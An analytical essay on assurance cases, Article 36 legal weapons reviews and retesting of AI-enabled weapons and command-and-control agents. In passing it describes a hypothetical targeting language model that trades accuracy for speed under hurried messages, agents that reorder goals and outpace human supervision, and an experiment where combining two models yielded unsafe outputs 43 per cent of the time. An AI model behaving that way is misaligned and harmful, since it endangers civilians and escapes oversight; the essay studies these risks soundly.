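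The Ministry of Defence had left the whole case to the aircraft's manufacturers, who took four years and charged several hundred thousand pounds. The crews and engineers at the aircraft's home base had no part in it, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation, although 40 per cent of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been properly dealt with. Haddon-Cave called such cases self-fulfilling prophecies, because their writers set out to argue that an aircraft is safe instead of asking how it might be unsafe.

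Hawkins reports that the engineer Nancy Leveson has made a similar criticism of safety cases in general. People who start with a conclusion tend to look for evidence that supports it and to ignore evidence that doesn't. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it may be impossible to write a case free of this bias.

Ethical claims are probably even more vulnerable. A leaking fuel pipe eventually causes a fire that reveals the fault, but a programme office can believe for years that its drone is "equitable" if nobody counts the drone's mistakes by region. The civilians who survive those mistakes may know the most about them, but they have even less contact with the people who write the assurance case than the Nimrod's crews did.

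### Claims too vague to fail

Almost no test result can disprove a claim such as "the weapon respects human judgement". If operators approve most of the false targets, programme staff can reply that the operators were free to refuse. The phrase "unacceptable risks" in the Pentagon framework has the same problem until someone states how much risk is unacceptable.

The claim about stopping attacks avoids this problem because it specifies a limit of 90 per cent, a single drone and a defined moment by which the soldier must act. *E-LENS* (2025), another method for ethical assurance, similarly requires specific evidence that a system satisfies each principle. Proportionality has no agreed pass mark, so the strongest claim a case can support about it is that a named and properly informed person judges each strike.

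### Why confidence doesn't add up

How confident reviewers should be in the top claim depends partly on how the doubts about its supporting claims are related, which is usually unknown. Suppose the top claim requires ten smaller claims to be true, and an expert is 95 per cent sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. If the ten could only be false together, because of one shared cause, the chance is 95 per cent. If no two could be false at once, it is only 50 per cent.

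Researchers have proposed more sophisticated calculations. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 of them for NASA and found implausible results in nine. In six, good evidence for some claims hid missing or contrary evidence about others.

In one of Graydon and Holloway's examples, a system was claimed to be safe because engineers had dealt with all 21 of its hazards. When Graydon and Holloway replaced good evidence about one hazard with strongly negative evidence, the calculated support for safety fell only from 0.801 to 0.765. They then described 19 of the hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the support fell to 0.079. A programme could therefore hide bad evidence about one hazard, such as attacks on buses, by dividing the other hazards into smaller ones.

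Another method based confidence in a list of hazards on whether the two engineers who wrote it had worked independently, attended training and had records of their competence. It could assign very high confidence to the list even if those records showed that both engineers were incompetent.

These are counterexamples, so they don't show how often the methods go wrong in ordinary use. But many people who write assurance cases are also sceptical of them. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative opinion of numerical methods and only two had used one on a real system. The interviewers recruited people they knew professionally, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

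The multiplication in the drone example is more defensible because it combines measured rates for steps that happen one after another. The product estimates how often a soldier can stop an attack. It isn't the probability that the whole argument is right, because none of the rates account for the chance that the simulator was misleading.

### Independent challenge and explicit defeaters

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who support safety cases, accept that confirmation bias is a credible objection. To address it, Hawkins proposes changing how people write cases. Each time the writers break a claim into smaller ones, they must look for reasons why the step might be wrong before continuing. Independent reviewers examine the case several times during development, while the design can still change. The writers also keep the argument about hazards separate from the argument about how good the evidence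 is, so that readers don't miss the main risk among pages on staff qualifications.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives a stricter rule. A claim with an open defeater counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, until someone refutes the defeater or accepts it as a remaining doubt. Under this rule, the drone's 93 per cent would not be enough to support the top claim until the team ran trials with rarer faults or a named official accepted the doubt. The official might accept it too easily, but investigators would later know who had accepted it and what that person had been told.

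There is some evidence that looking for defeaters works. Twelve of the people Diemert and colleagues interviewed had used them. One said their organisation had written safety cases for several releases of a product, then tried defeaters for the first time and found about 25 new problems, around 12 of which were hard to fix. This is one person's recollection, but it is a striking result for a product that already had several safety cases.

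Nobody has a clear rule for when to stop looking for defeaters, and a team can raise easy doubts just to dismiss them. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends recording why the writers raised or dismissed each one, so that reviewers can check the reasoning. The number of resolved defeaters is therefore a poor measure of a case's strength. A case with 49 of 50 defeaters resolved may be weaker than one with four of five resolved, if the first case's open defeater is that the drone can't recognise surrender.

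It is also unclear how much assurance cases improve safety. Wilkinson, who defended them in a review of one of Leveson's papers, conceded that there is little rigorous evidence either way, because major accidents are rare and it is hard to prove that a document prevented one. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", having the armed services rather than contractors write them, and giving front-line crews a major role.

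For a weapon like the drone, his advice would mean that soldiers who have flown it help write the argument. The service would still be judging a weapon that it wants, so the reviewers should come from outside the service. In the United States, DOT&E would be an obvious choice, if it has enough staff left after the 2025 cuts to read each argument closely.

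## Legal weapons reviews and reassessment after fielding

In a weapons review, lawyers decide whether a state may lawfully use a weapon. They usually rely on results from tests done before the weapon enters service. Those results can become misleading if engineers retrain the model, troops use the weapon somewhere new, or someone discovers a fault that the tests missed.

### What reviewers have to decide

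Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges every state party to determine whether the use of a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a weapon, so a state that buys the small attack drone from abroad has to review it even if the seller has already done so.

The vast majority of states are parties to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires legal reviews of new weapons, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Legal Review of New Weapons*. But The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* reported that fewer than 20 countries were known to hold reviews, with only Australia and New Zealand on record in the Asia-Pacific region. Cost may be part of the reason, because evidence about a weapon's performance is expensive to collect.

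*Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) reports that the United States has reviewed weapons as a matter of policy since 1974, three years before the treaty. Directive 2311.01 now requires a legal review of all new or modified weapons (Lieber Institute, *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*). This legal review is separate from the senior review under Directive 3000.09. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) reports that the United States also considers the duty to review weapons customary law, which would bind it without a treaty. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) examines the duty's legal status, among other questions.

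Reviewers check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright and whether it causes unnecessary suffering. They also check whether it is indiscriminate, meaning that troops can't direct it at a specific military objective or can't limit its effects as the law requires. Machine learning mostly affects whether a weapon is indiscriminate. A drone that often mistakes buses for tanks might be indiscriminate in a city, even if its warhead is ordinary.

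Australian reviewers judge a weapon by its normal or expected use, according to *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security and Defence* (2021). This limit is sensible because soldiers can misuse any weapon. Reviewers can also approve a weapon with conditions, such as a ban on flights over towns, or list corrections that the developer must make before another review. Troops can still use an approved weapon unlawfully, so commanders must judge each attack separately.

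Kwik (2025) notes in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* that lawyers disagree about whether the Article 36 duty to review new weapons covers software that only recommends targets. If it doesn't, a state could field a system like Maven without an Article 36 review.

### Error rates and lawful uses

A reviewer can learn little from an error rate without a description of where troops will use the weapon. Suppose the drone exactly meets its performance targets everywhere, reporting nine in ten tanks and wrongly reporting one in 1,000 civilian vehicles as armoured. The table shows what would happen in three invented areas.

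| Area | Tanks | Civilian vehicles | Tanks reported | Civilian vehicles reported | Share of reports that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front line | 100 | 100 | 90 | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| Farming district | 20 | 2,000 | 18 | 2 | 10% |
| City | 2 | 5,000 | 1.8 | 5 | 74% |

The drone performs equally well in all three areas, but about three in four of the targets it reports in the city are civilian. A lawyer could reasonably approve it for the front line and reject it for the city.

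Testers, in turn, can't choose representative images or decide how many trials to run until they know which uses the lawyers are considering. The two groups therefore have to work in rounds. The lawyers might propose farming districts as a lawful place to use the drone, the testers would measure its error rate there, and the lawyers could then restrict it to districts that most civilians have left.

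This cooperation has some international support. States at a Red Cross conference called for "rigorous and multidisciplinary review" of all new weapons, as ICRC's *Review of new weapons* records. But Roberson and colleagues write that reviews typically happen late in the purchase of a weapon, when there is little chance to change its design. They recommend starting in early design.

Tests can also help lawyers with questions that have no agreed pass mark. Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI*, suggests testing whether planning software offers less harmful ways to achieve the same result, such as a smaller munition or a different angle of attack. Comparing options avoids part of the difficulty of judging proportionality. If two strikes would destroy the same command post and one would endanger fewer people in a nearby clinic, almost everyone would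 agree which is better. But the test can't show whether the better strike would still cause excessive civilian harm. Callahan works for Scale AI, which develops such benchmarks, and so has a commercial interest in the method.

### The moral duty to test

A state that never signed Additional Protocol I may still have a moral duty to test its weapons. Regan and Davidovic (2023), in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, derive this duty from the ethics of preparing for war. They accept that a state may build up its armed forces to protect people from violent attack, but argue that it must do so in ways that minimise the risk of starting an unjust war or fighting unjustly.

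Some argue that AI-enabled weapons increase the risks of accidents and escalation. The weapons can fail outside the conditions they were designed for, and operators may not notice or understand the failure. In a crisis, a rival may also be unable to tell whether a machine's action was deliberate, and may retaliate for an accident. Deploying such weapons without rigorous testing and legal review therefore exposes people to risks that the state could have reduced.

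The argument makes a convincing case for some testing, but it is less clear from it how much is enough. Regan and Davidovic accept that testers can't eliminate every risk and may have to aim for weapons that fail without causing harm. A country under invasion could also appeal to their starting point, since a long delay may leave its own people unprotected. Like the IDA roadmap, they recommend fielding weapons gradually. They also want testers to compare AI with the alternatives, including a person doing the same job.

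Their second duty concerns rival states, which cannot see from the outside how capable a drone's software is and so may assume the worst and rush out weapons of their own with little testing. Regan and Davidovic suggest that governments avoid talk of an "arms race" and publish how they test weapons without revealing technical details. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, which lists testing among the "blockers" to rapid fielding, probably gives rivals the opposite impression.

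### Reliability for a task and a user

Wood argues in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that a weapon's reliability can be judged only for a particular task and a particular user. A rifle that rarely jams in a laboratory may jam often in a sandy desert, and a trained marine who regularly clears out the sand will have less trouble there than a beginner.

Wood gives the example of the anti-radiation missile, which generally homes in on the strongest radio source within its field of view and can't tell a military radar from a civilian transmitter. If troops fire it where both are present, it may well hit the civilian one. The missile would still have worked as designed, and Wood blames the people who used it in the wrong place.

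Suppose a drone's model wrongly reports one civilian vehicle in 1,000 as a target, and an experienced crew rejects 95 per cent of those reports. The crew will then approve an attack on one civilian vehicle in 20,000. With the same drone, a new crew that rejects only 60 per cent will approve an attack on one in 2,500, eight times as many. A test report should therefore state who operated the weapon as well as where.

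The argument is weaker for unknown faults. Troops can avoid the missile's mistakes because engineers know the rule it follows. But if no tester has found that a model misidentifies trucks in thin mist, even an excellent drone crew can't plan for that fault. Wood replies to a similar worry by comparing opaque AI to combat dogs, which can be reliable although nobody fully understands them. Handlers learn to trust a dog by watching it over a long period, so the comparison supports continued testing in service.

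### From an incident to a new review

Kwik proposes "iterative assessment", in which militaries keep reassessing AI after they field it. Lawyers would treat their approval as provisional, collect evidence from operations without waiting for complaints, and revise the approval quickly when they learn something new. In the meantime, commanders would watch for civilian harm and change how they use the system.

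He illustrates this with an imaginary month-long operation. Autonomous drones kill several civilians because the patterns on their traditional clothing confuse the model from one particular angle. The testers had checked local clothing, but not from that angle. With some invented numbers, the process might go like this:

1. Troops report the incidents. Suppose tests suggested one wrongful attack in 1,000 flights, and ten platoons each make 20 flights in the first week. Three platoons each report one wrongful attack. Each commander might put it down to bad luck, but if the tests were right, the chance of three or more in 200 flights is only about 0.1 per cent. Officers can see this only if the platoons share their reports.
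2. Officers and engineers analyse the reports. The officers can tell that the victims were local civilians, but probably can't identify the clothing or the angle. Engineers may find the cause later if the drones recorded what their cameras saw and what the model reported.
3. Commanders restrict the drones. Kwik accepts several responses, including grounding them, flying them only after other surveillance has found no local civilians nearby, or using them only for defence where there are none to misidentify. He rejects flying them whenever nobody in distinctive clothing is in view, because at this stage the clothing is only a guess.
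4. Lawyers review the drone again. They might ban it from regions where people wear such clothing. If engineers retrain the model, testers check the new version from the angle that caused the mistakes.

The order matters because a formal review could easily take longer than the month-long operation. Commanders have to act before anyone knows the exact cause.

The problem in Kwik's second case is harder to fix. Officers use a language model to help analyse targets, and when they write to it in a hurry, the model starts to favour speed over accuracy. Many of the approved targets turn out to be civilians. The army could ban words such as "faster" from the officers' messages, but the model might also react to anger or desperation. Kwik thinks the most prudent course is to retire the system and test how different emotions in the messages affect it.

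Few of these ideas are new. Military doctrine already tells commanders to learn from past operations, but Kwik reports that they often collect too little information and mainly check whether they destroyed the target. If they don't count civilian deaths, they can't detect an increase. Reviews after adoption are currently only a recommendation, and Kwik acknowledges that the wording of Article 36 probably doesn't require them and that the process would be expensive.

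### When earlier test results stop counting

Most rules for repeating a legal review depend on a change to the weapon or its use. Britain repeats the review after any change in a system's "use or capability", and Australia after adaptations and modifications. Kwik points out that neither of his cases would trigger most such rules, because the systems never changed and people only later discovered faults that had been there from the start. A 2018 Belgian procedure comes closer to what he wants, because it requires another review when relevant new information appears.

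A change rarely makes all the earlier evidence worthless. Testers can work out which results depended on the part that changed, as in these examples for the drone.

| Change | Earlier results that still help | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers retrain the recognition model | warhead, flight and radio tests | recognition, on images the contractor hasn't seen |
| Troops move from desert to snow | tests of software rules, such as obeying a stop order | recognition, navigation and batteries in snow |
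| The enemy starts hiding tanks among buses | results for tanks in the open | recognition in mixed traffic |
| Each soldier supervises four drones, not one | tests of the drone alone | trials with operators |
| An incident reveals an unknown fault | results for very different conditions, with less confidence | searches around the conditions of the incident |

Retraining is the most common of these changes, and testers can sometimes save work by comparing the old and new versions. Suppose they run both versions on 50,000 unlabelled images of vehicles, nearly all civilian. The versions classify 60 images differently, so people only have to examine those. They find that 35 show civilian vehicles that only the new version classified as armoured, 10 show civilian vehicles that only the old version classified as armoured, and 15 show tanks.

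The new version therefore makes 25 more mistakes than the old one in 50,000 images, or 0.5 more per 1,000. If the original tests showed that the old version's error rate was below 1 in 1,000, the combined evidence supports only the claim that the new version's rate is below about 1.5 in 1,000. The drone needs a full new test before anyone can claim it meets its requirement. Even if the new version had made fewer mistakes, the comparison would be useful only for conditions the original tests covered, because both versions could make the same mistakes in other conditions.

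Moving to a new theatre is harder, because the old test results may describe conditions that don't occur there. Maven's drop in accuracy between Afghanistan and the Philippines shows how large the effect can be. Regan and Davidovic want testers to repeat some tests in each new environment. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) recommends a rigorous process for finding and fixing hazards before troops use a system in a new context.

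### AI agents in command systems

Evidence goes out of date even faster for AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps, choose which tools and sources to use, and often retain information from earlier work. In June 2026, the Department of War launched Agent Network, which will use agents to scan intelligence and operational systems and suggest options to commanders. The department promised "rigorous testing", but its 2024 manual for operational tests excludes generative AI.

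Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined whether existing methods could support such a promise. They collected 240 test practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified eight assumptions behind them. They argue that agents weaken all eight.

| What testers assume | How agents weaken the assumption |
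|---|---|
| They can describe the range of possible behaviour | Agents devise new actions as they work |
| They know the inputs in advance | Agents choose which sources to consult |
| The connected systems and tools stay the same | Agents can gain tools and helper agents after approval |
| Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | Each step affects the next, so small differences can grow |
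| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Stored memories change behaviour without an update |
| The goal stays fixed | Agents reorder their priorities |
| Tests of the parts predict how the whole behaves | Agents exchange messages that nobody specified in advance |
| A person can supervise the system | Agents may act too quickly and change too much |

One hypothetical system recommends where to send military units. It proposes moving a maintenance unit and, an hour before the main attack begins, moving the unit that protects that attack. A tester who treats both as "unit reassignments" might check only the first and miss the dangerous one.

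In another case, a system tracks ships and aircraft at sea for officers who work in shifts. It passes its inferences from one shift to the next along with real observations, and the next officer can't tell them apart. The software version hasn't changed since testers approved it, so the usual rules don't require a new test, even though the stored inferences now affect what the system does.

Testing agents separately can also be misleading. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe results 43 per cent of the time by combining two models, although each model complied less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone. The experiment involved a deliberate attack rather than a command system, but it shows why testers need to examine the whole group of agents.

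Richard and colleagues think testers can still support narrower claims, for example that an agent stays within a defined role or that software blocks certain actions. To detect when evidence is outdated, they suggest keeping a frozen copy of the approved system and giving it some of the same inputs as the system in service. Suppose two runs of the frozen copy disagree on 4 per cent of recommendations by chance. If the system in service disagrees with the copy on 15 per cent after six weeks, its behaviour has probably changed, and testers should find out why. The change may be an improvement, since the system in service has learned about the current campaign.

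Another proposal is for each approval to state when it expires and who is responsible for the remaining uncertainty. An approval might lapse after 60 days, or as soon as the system gains a new tool. This is practical, but nobody has established how large a change in behaviour should trigger a new test.

Richard and colleagues mostly inferred these problems from descriptions of agents and test methods and didn't run trials on military systems. They also excluded classical machine learning, so their findings don't apply directly to the drone's recognition model. They left the eighth assumption, human supervision, largely for later research, although it may matter most for ethical requirements.

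### Reforming reviews and sharing methods

This retesting would slow armies that want to update software within days. Wood and Hamilton note that testing a new version can take longer than developing the next one. If the review starts only when a weapon is ready for use, the reviewers are always behind, and any defect they find may force engineers to redo several later versions.

One proposal is to place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies so that review runs alongside development. The companies would decide when to ask for advice. The legal review, the senior review of autonomous weapons and ordinary testing use much of the same evidence, so better records from the start could speed up all three.

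A legal adviser could save months by warning a drone's developers early that they have no images of civilian tractors. But the companies that most need advice may be the least likely to ask for it. Advisers who helped shape a design could also find it hard to reject that design later, so other lawyers should make the final decision. Early advice can't shorten the long trials needed to show that a weapon meets a strict limit on errors.

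Countries could save some work by agreeing on methods. The 22 CNAS model practices came out of nearly two years of unofficial talks between American, Chinese, Indian and European experts. They include designing tests so that lawyers can use the results, checking whether fielded systems still meet their goals, and considering standards for investigating serious incidents. But the published summary contains no error limits or sample sizes, and no government has to follow the practices.

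A treaty could make such practices binding, but governments are still far from agreeing on one. In November 2026, a UN conference on conventional weapons failed to start negotiations on autonomous weapons. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) attributes this failure to American and Russian opposition. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal status remains unsettled. National reviews therefore remain the main legal check on these weapons before use.

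### The first victims

The most serious objection to learning from use is that people are harmed before a fault is found. In the example with ten platoons, three wrongful attacks revealed the fault, and the villagers who died gained nothing from the improvements that followed. Kwik compares his approach to drug certification, but people under a drone's flight path cannot consent or withdraw, as participants in drug trials normally can.

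Kwik replies that some faults will appear only in use, however careful the testers are, and that it would be unfair to blame commanders for failing to foresee them. His proposal adds to the existing duties to test, review and take precautions, and assumes that the army has already met them. It is meant to stop the same accident from happening again. If the drones had continued to make three wrongful attacks a week, grounding them after the first week would have prevented nine of the 12 attacks over four weeks.

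This is a good reason for armies to use what they learn after fielding, but it doesn't justify fielding the drone in the first place. Kwik partly acknowledges this when he calls refusing to authorise a risky system the most effective safeguard. The promise of later corrections also doesn't excuse an army from running the tests it can run beforehand. Although the angle that confused the drones was hard to predict, an army could have expected snow in Ukraine and tested for it.

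An army can reduce early civilian casualties from a new drone by using it first as a spotter, then letting it attack only in areas that civilians have left. It can also decide in advance how many incidents will ground the drone. The remaining risk is easier to defend if the drone replaces something worse, such as artillery that would kill more bystanders. Without that comparison, the army doesn't know whether the drone puts civilians in more danger than before. The CNAS model practices recommend caution and pause when effects are unknown, which would mean keeping the drone as a spotter until the army finds out.
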